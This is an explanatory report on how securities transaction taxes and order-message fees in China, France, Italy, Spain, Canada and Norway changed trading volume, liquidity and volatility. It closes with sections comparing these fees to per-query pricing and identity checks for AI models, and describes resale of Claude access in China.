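Someone who overpays for a share still owns part of a company, but all 18 put warrants issued in these years expired worthless because the share price was above the fixed selling price at the end. With no final payout, any trader's gain had to come from another trader who bought later or held too long.

China Daily (2007) reported that 617,800 investors, more than half of all warrant investors, lost money on four put warrants between 30 May and 29 June. The Shenzhen exchange warned traders and introduced temporary trading suspensions, and the Shanghai exchange told securities firms to report suspicious dealing. The warrant market was much smaller than the share market, although it was growing fast. According to China Daily's *Derivatives win over mainland investors* (2007), warrants made up 16% of all trading in Shanghai in the first half of the year. Because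 only five put warrants existed, a sum that was modest by share-market standards was enough to move their prices a long way.

By the break-even rule from the first section, a tax that moves speculation into a more harmful market can do more harm than good even if many speculators quit. Nobody has measured how much more harmful the warrants were than overpriced shares. The tax was meant for short-term speculators, who had the most to gain from switching to warrants.

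### Other changes to the stamp tax

China has changed its stamp tax many times, so the 2007 increase can be compared with other changes. Deng, Liu and Wei (2018), in *One fundamental and two taxes*, studied seven changes between 1997 and 2008 using 53 companies whose shares were listed both on the mainland and in Hong Kong. Each company's mainland and Hong Kong shares carried the same dividends and votes, but the mainland tax applied only to the mainland shares. Capital controls largely kept investors in each market out of the other, so trades that left the taxed shares could not easily move to the Hong Kong shares used for comparison.

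The paper compares the 240 trading days before each change with the 240 days after it. On average, mainland share prices were about a fifth less volatile under the higher tax. Turnover was about 42% lower. The paper gives this fall as 55%, but that figure is a difference in logarithms.

The table shows each change separately, with logarithms converted to percentages. Both effects are relative to the same companies' shares in Hong Kong. Turnover is the percentage of a company's market value that changes hands in a day.

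| Date | Tax on buying and selling | Relative volatility | Relative daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 0.6% to 1.0% | −57% | −1.24 points |
| June 1998 | 1.0% to 0.8% | +11% | +0.77 points |
| November 2001 | 0.8% to 0.4% | +73% | +0.94 points |
| January 2005 | 0.4% to 0.2% | +57% | +0.34 points |
| May 2007 | 0.2% to 0.6% | −12% | −0.33 points |
| April 2008 | 0.6% to 0.2% | −15% | +0.13 points |
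| September 2008 | 0.2% to 0.1% | −26% | +0.13 points |

Turnover moved in the opposite direction to the tax every time. Volatility did too until 2008, when it fell on the mainland alongside two tax cuts. Deng and colleagues attribute the reversal to professional investors, who tend to be better informed and by then made up more of the market. They also found that a higher tax raised volatility in the individual shares that institutions traded most. The global financial crisis could be another reason for the 2008 result, since more volatile prices in Hong Kong would make the mainland look less volatile by comparison. The Asian financial crisis could have exaggerated the large fall in volatility after May 1997 in the same way.

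Other researchers disagree more about volatility than about volume. Su and Zheng looked at 14 tax changes on the two mainland exchanges from 1991 onwards. Increases averaging 22 basis points coincided with a 28% fall in trading volume, and cuts averaging 17 basis points with an 89% rise. Volatility rose after both. This may be because governments tend to change the tax when prices are already moving sharply, and the study compared each market only with its own past. Wang and Li (2012), in *Impact of the Securities Transaction Tax on Stock Markets*, also found lower volume under a higher tax, and mixed effects on volatility. Peng, Tang and Wang (2014), in *Adjustment of the Stamp Duty on Stock Transactions*, looked only at the short-term effects of the last three changes and doubted that the tax had much influence on volume or volatility. Hu (1998) found that Hong Kong's stamp duty and taxes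 in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had no significant effect on volatility or turnover.

The 1997 increase is the closest match to 2007, because both added 0.4 percentage points to the cost of buying and selling. In 1997 the put warrants did not yet exist, and capital controls made it hard to trade the same companies in Hong Kong, so a mainland speculator who wanted to avoid the tax had few other places to trade. Deng and colleagues say that capital controls gave the tax a better chance of working as intended.

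The same controls were in force in 2007, but by then speculators could switch to warrants, which were untaxed, without leaving the mainland. Deng and colleagues compared only shares and found less turnover and less volatile prices in 2007, which looks like a modest success. Because their comparison leaves out the warrant bubble, their figures cannot show whether the tax deterred speculation or moved it to warrants.

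The government could have closed the gap in the tax fairly easily. Warrants traded on the same two exchanges as shares and through the same brokers, so it could have taxed them from the morning the tax on shares rose. Instead it cut the tax on shares back to 0.1% for each side on 24 April 2008, according to a notice from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. By then only one put warrant had yet to expire.

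## The French and Italian transaction taxes of 2012 and 2013

France in 2012 and Italy in 2013 taxed trades only in the shares of their larger companies, so researchers could compare those shares with smaller companies' untaxed shares on the same exchanges. China raised its stamp tax on every mainland share at once, so researchers had to look to Hong Kong for untaxed shares. Some researchers studying the European taxes also had records that sorted trades by type of trader. The closer comparison and the trader records make it easier to estimate how much trading a small charge removes, where that trading goes and what happens to prices.

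### What the two countries taxed

France's earlier transaction tax had the same flaw as Sweden's. From 1893 to 2008, France taxed trades that went through financial firms established there, according to Capelle-Blancard's *The Financial Transaction Tax* (2017), a review for the French market regulator's advisory board. Once money could cross borders freely, investors could easily avoid the tax by using a foreign broker. In the 2000s the tax raised only €200 million to €300 million a year, although trading had grown enormously.

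France's new tax started on 1 August 2012. It charged 0.2% on purchases of shares in companies with a head office in France and a market value above €1 billion. Whether the tax is due depends on the company whose shares are bought, not on the broker, and the buyer's location makes no difference, as with British stamp duty. President Sarkozy had planned a rate of 0.1%, and President Hollande's new government doubled it shortly before the start. The tax covered 109 companies in its first year, according to Coelho's *Dodging Robin Hood* (2014).

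France taxes only the shares a buyer has added by the end of the day. A fund that buys 10,000 shares in the morning and sells 8,000 of them in the afternoon pays tax on 2,000. Capelle-Blancard estimates that this rule leaves 80% to 90% of share trading in France and Britain untaxed. France also exempted market makers and nearly all derivatives, and did not tax depositary receipts until December 2012.

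Italy's tax began on 1 March 2013 and covered Italian companies worth €500 million or more. In 2013 the rate was 0.12% for trades on an exchange and 0.22% for trades over the counter, which dealers arrange privately. After that, the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%. Italy exempted fewer market makers than France and taxed depositary receipts from the start. From September 2013 it also charged flat fees on share derivatives, which came to at most about 0.02% of a contract's value.

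Both countries also taxed high-frequency traders, who use computers to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. France charged 0.01%, but only on traders operating in France who changed or cancelled more than 80% of their orders within half a second. Traders avoided the tax so easily that it raised no money.

### Finding a fair comparison

The size threshold gives researchers two untaxed comparison groups. Smaller French companies face the same economy and politics as the taxed ones, but their shares trade less. Large Dutch and Belgian companies are closer in size to the taxed ones, and their shares trade on the same platform because Euronext runs the exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam and Brussels. If trading in large French companies falls relative to both groups, neither company size nor French politics explains it well. Umlauf, by contrast, had to compare Stockholm with New York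 and London, so events in Sweden could have produced his results.

*The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2014) compares the taxed shares with those of smaller French companies and foreign companies on Euronext, then repeats the analysis with German shares. Trading in the taxed shares fell relative to the untaxed ones.

Smaller French companies are a more doubtful comparison than foreign ones. Coelho points out that a growing company just below the threshold may become subject to the tax later, so its investors may react early. She had only 35 such companies to work with. Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta (2013), in *The impact of the French Tobin tax*, found that trading fell by a similar proportion in small companies that France did not tax. Something other than the tax may have reduced trading in all French shares that autumn,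 or the tax may have put investors off French shares in general. The foreign comparisons make it unlikely that the tax had no effect, but Becchetti's result is a reason to distrust any estimate that relies on small companies alone.

### How much trading disappeared

In the simplest version of the calculation, by Capelle-Blancard, average daily trading in a large French company's shares fell 20%, from €50 million in the six months before the tax to €40 million in the six months after. Trading in large foreign companies on the same exchange fell 10% over the same period, so he attributes only the other 10 percentage points to the tax.

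The main estimates for the French tax range from about 3% to 24%.

| Study | Comparison shares | Estimated fall in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho | Large Dutch and Belgian companies | 24% in the first month |
| Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk | Large foreign companies on Euronext | 10% in total, 20% for the average share |
| Colliard and Hoffmann | Dutch companies | 10% on average, 20% for less liquid shares |
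| Eichfelder and colleagues | Large companies in London and Frankfurt | About 3% in the long run |

A comparison with the largest London shares put the fall at about a fifth.

*Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) explains much of the spread between 10% and 20% in estimates of how far trading fell. Euronext pays rebates to high-frequency traders who keep offering to buy and sell its most active shares. The tax hardly affected trading in these shares, while trading in the other taxed shares fell by a fifth. An estimate that weights every company equally therefore shows a larger fall than one based on the total value traded, because the busiest shares dominate the total.

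The choice of months to compare matters even more. If investors normally make 100 trades a month but bring ten August trades forward to July to avoid the tax, July has 110 trades and August has 90. That looks like an 18% fall, although the total number of trades hasn't changed. Coelho's 24% comes from comparing the last three weeks of July and August, adjusted for the same weeks of 2011. When she compared months further from the start date, the fall was still 18%, so she treated only 6 percentage points as temporary.

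Eichfelder and colleagues, who documented the rush to buy before the start date, think she and most others mistook a short-run reaction for a lasting one. After allowing for the rush, they found a lasting fall of 10% to 14% in trading of taxed shares outside the rebate scheme, and no significant fall for those within it. Shares outside the scheme made up only about a quarter of taxed trading, so the overall fall was 2.7% to 3.6%. Even the fall outside the scheme was not statistically significant in their main specification, so the lasting effect on total trading could be close to zero.

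They also chose their comparison shares differently. Trading rose in untaxed shares that were cheap to trade and could substitute for the French ones. If some of that increase was in the Euronext shares that other researchers used as a comparison, those researchers counted it twice in their estimates. This is less of a problem with London and Frankfurt shares, though investors can switch to them too.

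Capelle-Blancard, who supports such taxes, thinks a 10% to 20% fall in trading is small compared with its growth. The number of trades in French shares rose 24% in 2014 and 29% in 2015, so he thinks the tax delayed growth by a few quarters. But trading might have grown from a higher level without the tax.

### Where the trades went

Coelho tried to separate three responses that other studies had added together. Investors can move money out of taxed shares altogether, which she calls real substitution. They can keep the shares but trade them earlier or less often, which is retiming. Or they can make much the same bet through a different trading platform or kind of contract.

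Real substitution seems to have been small. The number of shares is fixed in the short run, so if investors want to leave, the price has to fall until somebody agrees to hold their shares. Coelho found that an expected tax increase of 0.1 percentage points lowered share prices by about 1% relative to the comparison group, far less than a simple model predicted. She warns that this result depends heavily on which announcement dates she uses. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk found no drop in French share prices relative to Dutch or German ones after any of six announcements about the tax.

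Retiming was clearest in French over-the-counter trading, which fell by about 45% for taxed shares in August 2012 and had almost fully recovered by September. In Italy, over-the-counter trading fell 85% relative to trading in Spanish companies' shares and stayed low for months. Trading on the Milan exchange did not fall measurably. Coelho thinks that dealers moved their trades to the exchange, where the tax rate was half as high, and that these trades hid a fall in ordinary exchange trading.

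The change in total trading does not depend on whether she is right. By her figures, a third of trading in Italian shares had taken place over the counter, so an 85% fall there and no change on the exchange reduced total trading by 28%. *Italian and French Trading Volumes Hit by FTT* (Flanagan, 2014) reported a similar estimate by the bank Credit Suisse, that average daily trading in Italian shares had fallen 29.7% since January and February 2013, while trading in other European shares had risen 4.5%. Trading in those two months may have been unusually heavy because Italy held a contentious election at the end of February.

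Switching to derivatives is harder to measure. Contracts for differences were the obvious choice, as in Britain, but dealers did not have to report them, so Coelho looked for indirect signs. Trading on the Milan exchange fell by a further 20.6% around June 2013, when newspapers reported that Italy was delaying its derivatives tax. She infers that the news made more investors realise that the share tax was permanent and that derivatives were a cheaper alternative. Capelle-Blancard sees no evidence that French investors switched to these contracts. Without records of the contracts, neither could rule out a large shift.

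### An elasticity of −135

Coelho estimates an elasticity of about −135 for high-frequency trading on exchanges, compared with roughly −0.5 to −1.7 in earlier studies of share trading. She measures the tax against the whole cost of a trade, which she puts at 3% of the share's value. A levy of 0.01% raises that cost by a third of one percent, which at this elasticity would cut high-frequency trading by 45%.

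She could not observe high-frequency trading separately. Instead, she assumed that it made up 40% of exchange trading in both countries and that each group of traders reacted equally strongly in France and Italy. The lasting fall in exchange trading is then a weighted sum of two responses, one to the levy on high-frequency trading and one to the main tax. With *h* for the elasticity of high-frequency traders and *f* for that of everyone else, her equations are:

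France: 0.4 × (0.01/3) × *h* + 0.6 × (0.2/3) × *f* = −0.31

Italy: 0.4 × (0.02/3) × *h* + 0.6 × (0.1/3) × *f* = −0.425

The solution is *h* = −135 and *f* = −3.25. The French figure of 31% is the fall she measured in the most heavily traded shares. The Italian figure of 42.5% is an inference, since she observed no fall on the Milan exchange. She assumed that all the trades missing from the over-the-counter market had moved to the exchange, which would have added 42.5% to its volume. If so, something must have removed the same amount.

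The estimate depends on that assumption. If dealers had abandoned about two thirds of the missing trades, the hidden fall in Milan would be 15.5%, and the same equations would give an elasticity of zero for high-frequency traders. Their costs are also well below 3%, and Coelho treats −135 as an upper bound that could be at least 80% too large.

The French levy also raised no money, and Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign that it affected trading. High-frequency traders did trade much less in taxed French shares, but the levy is a poor explanation for the drop because they never paid it. The finding that they are very sensitive to costs is plausible, but the −135 figure should not be used to predict how anyone else would respond to a small fee.

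### Few trades moved abroad

Coelho's finding on foreign trading is better supported. Unlike Sweden, France and Italy taxed the shares wherever people traded them, so using a London broker did not avoid the tax. For the first four months of the French tax, investors could have avoided it by buying depositary receipts in the United States. In January 2012, brokers suspended orders to swap French shares for these receipts because of rumours about the tax. But trading in the French shares did not fall significantly relative to trading in the receipts, as it would have if many investors had switched to them.

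Coelho concluded that moving abroad was no longer the main way to avoid such a tax, because investors had easier options at home. Her data on depositary receipts are limited, since they cover only receipts still trading when she wrote and do not show how many were outstanding. Still, her conclusion fits the design of the tax and the British experience.

The same design made the taxes easiest to avoid for the fastest traders, although both governments wanted to reduce short-term speculation. Someone who used to hold French shares for three days could avoid the tax by selling them on the day of purchase. Eichfelder and colleagues describe this as a rebate of 20 basis points for day trading. A long-term investor would not start day trading to save 0.2%, but a short-term trader might.

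### Which traders left

Colliard and Hoffmann used records that sorted traders into three groups by speed, along with data on large investors' holdings, to examine whether a tax mainly removes noise traders, as Stiglitz expected, or mainly reduces liquidity, as opponents fear. Total trading could fall in either case.

High-frequency traders cut their activity in taxed French shares by 35%, more than any other group, although they owed almost no tax. They usually end the day holding no shares, which left France nothing to tax. Colliard and Hoffmann give two reasons for the cut. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made it less profitable to accept other people's offers. Other investors also traded less, which left fewer mismatched prices to exploit and fewer buyers and sellers to connect.

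This explains how a tax that missed most trading could have such a broad effect. If only 10% to 20% of trading owed the tax, a 10% fall in total trading equals at least half of the trading France taxed. Taxed trading is unlikely to have fallen that much while untaxed trading continued as before, so part of the loss probably came from people who owed no tax but depended on those who did.

The mix of shareholders changed in the direction Tobin and Stiglitz wanted. Frequent traders reduced their holdings of French shares, while infrequent traders increased theirs. Investors also traded their remaining holdings less, and the most active investors cut back the most. Colliard and Hoffmann think longer-term owners could improve how companies are run, but they did not measure this.

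Prices did not improve, even though the mix of shareholders did. Colliard and Hoffmann found that market quality declined moderately overall, hardly changed for the most liquid shares, and declined significantly for less liquid shares outside Euronext's rebate scheme. They found no support for the theory that removing some traders makes prices better, and concluded that the loss of liquidity mattered more. Galvani and Ackman (2021), in *Financial transaction tax, liquidity, and informational efficiency*, found a similar pattern in Italy, where the gap between buying and selling prices widened more for medium-sized companies than for large ones. But for the vast majority of companies, a given volume of trading moved prices by the same amount as before.

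### What happened to prices

Most other studies found little effect on prices. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk found that a trade of a given size moved prices no more than before, and that volatility did not change significantly. Four of the five French studies that Capelle-Blancard reviewed found no significant change in the gap between buying and selling prices. The European Central Bank (2013) reached the same conclusion when it compared French and Dutch shares, and attributed the result to the exemption for market makers. Its analysis used Colliard and Hoffmann's method, so it is not independent of their work.

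Price efficiency is harder to test, because nobody knows what a share is worth. One common test is whether past price changes help to predict later ones. In an efficient market they should not, and if they do, news is reaching prices slowly or traders are overreacting to it. Colliard and Hoffmann found that French share prices became more predictable when measured day by day. Eichfelder and colleagues found no significant change over longer periods. Both results can be true, because a market can take longer to correct small errors within a day and still be just as accurate over weeks.

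Results on volatility also differ, but only slightly. Becchetti and colleagues found that prices moved less within each day after the French tax took effect. Eichfelder and colleagues found weak evidence of lower volatility over longer periods, mostly in the less liquid shares. Coelho found no clear effect in France. In Italy, prices on the Milan exchange moved more within each day, and the gap between over-the-counter buying and selling prices narrowed by six basis points.

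Two versions of the work by Cipriani and colleagues support opposite theories. Their simulated tax on New York shares improved prices, but a 2019 version had found the opposite. In that version, informed traders were more sensitive to cost than noise traders, and even a tax of five basis points kept prices from reaching the correct value on a sizeable share of days. The French results lie between these two. The tax removed some short-term traders, but it did not remove enough bad trading, or spare enough good trading, to improve prices.

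The French tax also raised less than the €1.5 billion a year the government first expected, bringing in between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017. Coelho attributes up to 60% of the early shortfalls in France and Italy to the drop in trading. Her calculation for France used the temporary August falls in trading, so the lasting drop would explain less of the shortfall there.

### Spain's tax and France's higher rates

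Spain followed on 16 January 2021 with a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in Spanish companies worth more than €1 billion. KPMG (2020) described it as similar but not identical to the French and Italian taxes. Gallego López (2024) notes in *Goals, Effects and Challenges of the Financial Transaction Tax* that those taxes cover some transactions that Spain's does not.

Trading on the Spanish exchange fell 11.9% in 2021, according to The Corner's *The Number Of Investors In The Spanish Stock Market Falls By 35%*, but Spanish shares also performed poorly that year. Martínez Pastor and Losada (2023), in *Analysys of the implementation of the Spanish Financial Transaction Tax*, a study for the Spanish regulator, compared taxed shares with similar foreign ones and with Spanish companies outside the tax. They found limited and mostly temporary effects. Trading in the taxed shares fell at first, but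 some of the over-the-counter trading returned. Volatility rose at first and tended to fall later. These results agree with Eichfelder and colleagues' finding that the first weeks exaggerate the effect.

France has doubled its original rate, raising the tax to 0.3% in January 2017 and to 0.4% on 1 April 2025. AMAFI, a French association of financial firms, published an impact study, *Financial Transaction Tax* (AMAFI, 2025), while parliament was debating further changes. The study compared 118 large French companies with large companies in Germany, Spain, Italy and Britain, and found that trading in the French companies' shares fell by about 13% relative to the others. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices did not change significantly.

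The estimated 13% fall is uncertain, with a 95% margin of error that runs from roughly no effect to a fall of about 27%. The new rate took effect within days of the American tariff announcements of April 2025, which set off heavy trading around the world, and the reference period was only six weeks. It would also be odd for an extra 0.1 percentage points to cut trading by more than Colliard and Hoffmann found for the original 0.2%.

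Trading in the shares of smaller French companies, which owe no tax, rose more than trading in similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to AMAFI. AMAFI treats this as a sign that the tax, rather than France itself, put investors off the larger companies. Investors may also have moved from taxed French shares to untaxed ones, in which case part of the fall in trading of taxed shares was displacement.

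## Canada's fee on every order message

Canada started charging traders for every message they sent to a stock exchange four months before France's levy on cancelled orders began. A message is an order to buy or sell, a change to that order, its cancellation or a completed trade. The French levy had a threshold that fast traders could easily stay under, but the Canadian fee had none. Coelho could only infer how strongly high-frequency traders react to a small levy, while the Canadian records show what individual trading accounts did.

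A fee on every order message charges a trader who sends a thousand orders to get one trade about a thousand times as much as a trader who sends one, while a tax on completed trades charges both the same. Market makers usually send many orders for each trade. Suppose one offers to buy an oil company's shares at $20.00 and sell them at $20.02, hoping to earn the two-cent difference. Whenever the oil price moves, the market maker has to replace both offers before somebody takes the outdated one, and it can end up replacing them many times before anyone trades.

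The closest counterpart in AI is the price a user pays for each request to a model. It too falls most heavily on whoever sends the most requests, even if few of them lead to anything useful.

### How the charge worked

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC) supervised the country's brokers and share trading and recovered its costs from the firms it oversaw. Growing message traffic made surveillance more expensive. IIROC published its fee plan in November 2010 and brought it into force on 1 April 2012, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Commission Approval* (2012).

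Until then, IIROC had billed firms by the volume they traded. The new system divided technology costs among firms by their share of all messages, and the remaining costs by their share of all trades. IIROC (2012) expected about 85% of firms to pay less and 15% to pay more.

IIROC was dividing a fixed bill, so the price of a message depended on how many messages all traders sent. If they had all sent half as many, each message would have cost twice as much. A trader who cut back saved money mainly by shifting costs to others.

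*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) is the main study of the change. It cites an estimate by the bank CIBC that in April 2012 a message cost about C$0.00022 and a trade about C$0.055. It puts the old charge at about 2.2 cents for a typical trade of 200 shares. The table applies these figures to traders who send different numbers of messages.

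| Messages per completed trade | Old charge per trade | New charge per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 50 | 2.2 cents | 6.6 cents |
| 1,000 | 2.2 cents | 27.5 cents |

Anyone who sends fewer than 250 messages per trade pays more through the new charge per trade than through the message fee. Both charges took effect on the same day, so researchers cannot fully separate their effects using the data.

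Traders could not avoid the fee by switching to another Canadian marketplace. From April 2012 the fee for each trade and message was the same on all of them, according to a notice from the Toronto Stock Exchange (2012). In that respect it resembled British stamp duty more than Sweden's tax on brokers.

### Who cut back

Malinova and colleagues compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies on the Toronto exchange. Of the 3,516 anonymous trading accounts in their data, 94 were in the top 5% for both total messages and messages per trade. These 94 accounts sent 82% of all messages. They also provided the waiting offer in about 48% of all trades, so most of them were probably market makers.

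Messages from the 94 heavy senders fell by about 31%. Total messages dropped from 20.0 million a day to 14.6 million, and the heavy senders' share fell from 84.4% to 79.5%, so everyone else sent only about 4% fewer. The study has no comparison group outside Canada, and April was a quieter month, with the value traded in the average share down 24%. But a quiet month alone would probably not have affected heavy senders so much more than the rest, and this difference is the best evidence that the charge caused the fall.

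The response looks large for the amount of money involved. The average heavy account sent 250,000 messages and took part in about 5,000 trades a day, so its message charge was about $55 a day. Its total bill would have risen from about $110 to $330.

Malinova and colleagues think the charge deterred traders more than its size suggests because it was uncertain. Traders did not know the price of a message in advance, and estimating it meant predicting how many messages everyone else would send. If other heavy senders left, those who remained could face a very large bill. Flanagan (2012), in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*, reported from a conference six weeks after the change that high-frequency traders were paying less than some people had expected, while dealers were paying more.

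Some of the missing messages could have moved to other exchanges, since the Toronto exchange handled only about 62% of Canadian share trading. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used records from all Canadian exchanges and found that high-frequency traders sent 21% fewer orders and made 15% fewer trades in the three months after the change than in the three months before. Movement within Canada therefore cannot explain most of the fall. Neither set of records covers New York, where many large Canadian companies' shares also trade.

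### Who gained and who lost

Before the change, the high-frequency firm Getco warned IIROC that market makers would update their offers less often, take more risk and want more compensation for it. The data fit this prediction. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%. Traders whose offers were waiting in the market earned about 0.5 basis points more per trade from the wider gap but lost about 1.1 basis points more because prices moved against them in the next five minutes, so providing liquidity became less profitable.

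In the 2013 version of the study, small private investors did not pay a significantly wider spread when they traded immediately. But their average loss on offers they left waiting, which make up almost half of their trading, rose from 1.6 to 5.2 basis points, measured against the closing price. Large institutions earned more on trades they made immediately, but their overall returns did not change significantly.

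A revised version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports less favourable results. The gap widened by 13%, and private investors paid 9% more for immediate trades. The cost of large institutional orders that traded immediately rose by almost 29%. By 2016 the study was circulating as *Taxing high frequency market making: Who pays the bill*. Every version reports losses for private investors, but they differ on how those losses arose.

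Korajczyk and Murphy found that very large trades became cheaper. They studied about 1.2 million institutional trades of at least $100,000 each and split the cost into a fixed part, which reflects the gap between buying and selling prices, and a part that grows with the size of the trade. After the change, the fixed part rose by 3.0 basis points and the part that grows with size fell by 14.5%. For a trade of size *S*, the change in cost in basis points was

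3.0 − 0.98 × ln(*S* / $100,000)

A $100,000 trade therefore cost about $30 more, and a $10 million trade about $1,500 less. The break-even size was about $2.1 million. Only 7% of the institutional trades were larger, but they made up about 45% of the money traded.

Large trades became cheaper because the fee made it harder for fast traders to compete with them. A fund that wants $10 million of a share buys it in small pieces over several hours. Fast traders notice the pattern and buy too, raising the price of the remaining pieces. They also change their waiting offers as they learn more, and the fee made this more expensive. The institutions with the best trading records benefited most, as the part of their costs that grows with trade size fell 27.5%. Korajczyk and Murphy suggest that cheap messages may discourage investors from paying for research, because fast traders take some of the profit.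 The fee could therefore have made prices more accurate, but they measured only trading costs.

The heaviest senders thus provided a service to small traders but made large trades more expensive. A fee based only on the number of messages reduces both activities.

### Italy's charge on excess orders

On 2 April 2012, one day after the Canadian change, the Milan stock exchange began charging firms that sent many more orders than they traded. Consob, the Italian market regulator, had asked the exchange to curb "excessive" orders, according to the trade publication The TRADE. Consob's chairman worried that fast traders who suddenly cancel orders give a false picture of how much others are willing to trade, which helps manipulators.

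A firm paid nothing for its first 100 orders per completed trade each day. It paid €0.01 for each order above that ratio, €0.02 above 500 per trade and €0.025 above 1,000 per trade, up to €1,000 a day. For example, a firm that made 1,000 trades and sent 150,000 orders would have paid for 50,000 of them, or €500.

*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from five other European countries, two months before and after the change. The number of shares on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and about 30% across the best five price levels. Trades moved prices about 45% more. Turnover fell by about 10%, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices did not change significantly.

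Friederich and Payne concluded that much of the order flow that disappeared had been genuine, because each trade moved prices further after the change. If many of the cancelled orders had never been serious, as one objection holds, losing them should not have made trading more expensive. The harm is disputed, however, because a later comparison with German shares found no meaningful effect on liquidity.

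Only about three of the exchange's 90 or so member firms would have paid most of the charge if they had kept sending orders at their earlier rate. They soon sent so many fewer orders that the charge raised almost nothing. Friederich and Payne doubt that a maximum charge of €1,000 a day was enough to cause this, and suspect that the firms feared stricter rules if they ignored the regulator.

Rival exchanges traded the same shares without Milan's charge, so trading could move elsewhere more easily than in Canada. But Friederich and Payne found that liquidity also fell across all the exchanges combined. Milan's share of trading dropped from 81.7% to 78.7%. If total turnover fell by 10%, then for every 100 euros of earlier trading, Milan lost about 10.9 and its rivals gained about 0.9, or only about 8% of Milan's loss. This figure is rough because the estimated fall in total turnover is only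 weakly significant. Friederich and Payne suggest that prices on the rival exchanges depended on Milan's, or that the same few firms supplied liquidity on all of them. Either would explain why the rivals did not pick up most of the lost business.

### Exempting useful orders

The Oslo exchange tried to charge only for orders that did not help other traders. From September 2012, a trader who sent more than 70 orders per trade in a month paid 0.05 kroner for each extra order. The count excluded orders that stayed in place for more than a second and changes that improved the price or the amount on offer. A market maker who keeps offers open in a calm market would therefore pay little.

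Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders with many orders per trade cut back under Oslo's charge, while liquidity and volatility did not get worse. They credit the charge's exemptions, and contrast Oslo with Italy and Canada. But the charge may also have been too weak to do much harm. The exchange-wide average was 17.3 orders per trade in spring 2012 and 16.7 that autumn, which is not a significant change, though among the largest companies it fell from 27.8 to 20.3.

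The American exchange Direct Edge had less success with a similar penalty, which it introduced in June 2012 and dropped three months later. It told the US regulator that the penalty may have discouraged orders that benefit the market, such as offers at several price levels in rarely traded shares.

Canada also made exceptions for registered market makers, but many of the high-frequency firms that did the same job informally paid in full. CIRO, which replaced IIROC, still charges for messages and trades. In 2024 it proposed ending the discount on trades for qualified market makers, according to Mondaq's *CIRO's Proposed Integrated Fee Model*.

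The heaviest users of AI may also be mostly people who provide a service to others, but this needs testing. A company that answers customers' questions with a model may send millions of requests, and so may a firm that scans other people's software for security flaws. Someone who wants help with a single dangerous step in building a weapon may need only a few. A per-query fee would then fall mainly on the companies and hardly affect the would-be weapon builder. It would do more against misuse that depends on volume, such as sending personalised scam messages to a million people, if each message earns the scammer less than it costs to write.

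## Identity checks on Claude and ChatGPT and the resale market in China

An identity check takes a customer a few minutes and removes their anonymity, however much they then use the model, whereas the total paid in per-query fees rises with use. The check is therefore a small burden for resellers, who can use one passport to open an account that serves many buyers. Resellers in China were already selling access to American models when OpenAI and Anthropic started asking for passports, and they were still doing so months later.

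### The checks since 2025

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, started with organisations. In April 2025 it began asking companies and developers to verify themselves before using some of its more advanced models through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. Verification required a government ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the measure a "baby step" and pointed out that criminals can also hijack other people's accounts.

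OpenAI's old rule let one passport verify about four organisations a year, so a banned user could return within three months. By October 2026 a person could verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. An organisation that fails the check keeps the access it already had.

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries in other countries. Its first step, in September 2025, was to bar any company that is more than 50% owned by companies based in places it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and the companies could use Claude to train competing models. The change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according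 to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a physical government ID and a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the aims as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's policies and obeying the law. Anthropic says users may see the request during routine checks or when they try to use "certain capabilities", which it does not name. A new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. A spokesperson said it applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By August Anthropic was also verifying businesses.

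Some identity checks have little to do with misuse. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reports that since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated which ChatGPT users are under 18, and that adults it mistakes for minors have to show a document and take a live selfie to lift the restrictions.

### Why resold access is cheap

Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) describes the resale market in detail. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on public discussions among Chinese developers, informal conversations and desk research. A developer in China usually pays a resale proxy 1 yuan, roughly 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian puts the discount at 70% to 90%.

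In the financial cases, avoiding a charge usually cost something, but people who buy resold Claude pay far less than those who buy it from Anthropic. The resale market would therefore attract customers even if Anthropic checked nobody's identity. Qian says that these customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies, and that resellers were already thriving in 2025, before the selfie checks. This makes the size of the market a poor measure of how many people the checks displaced.

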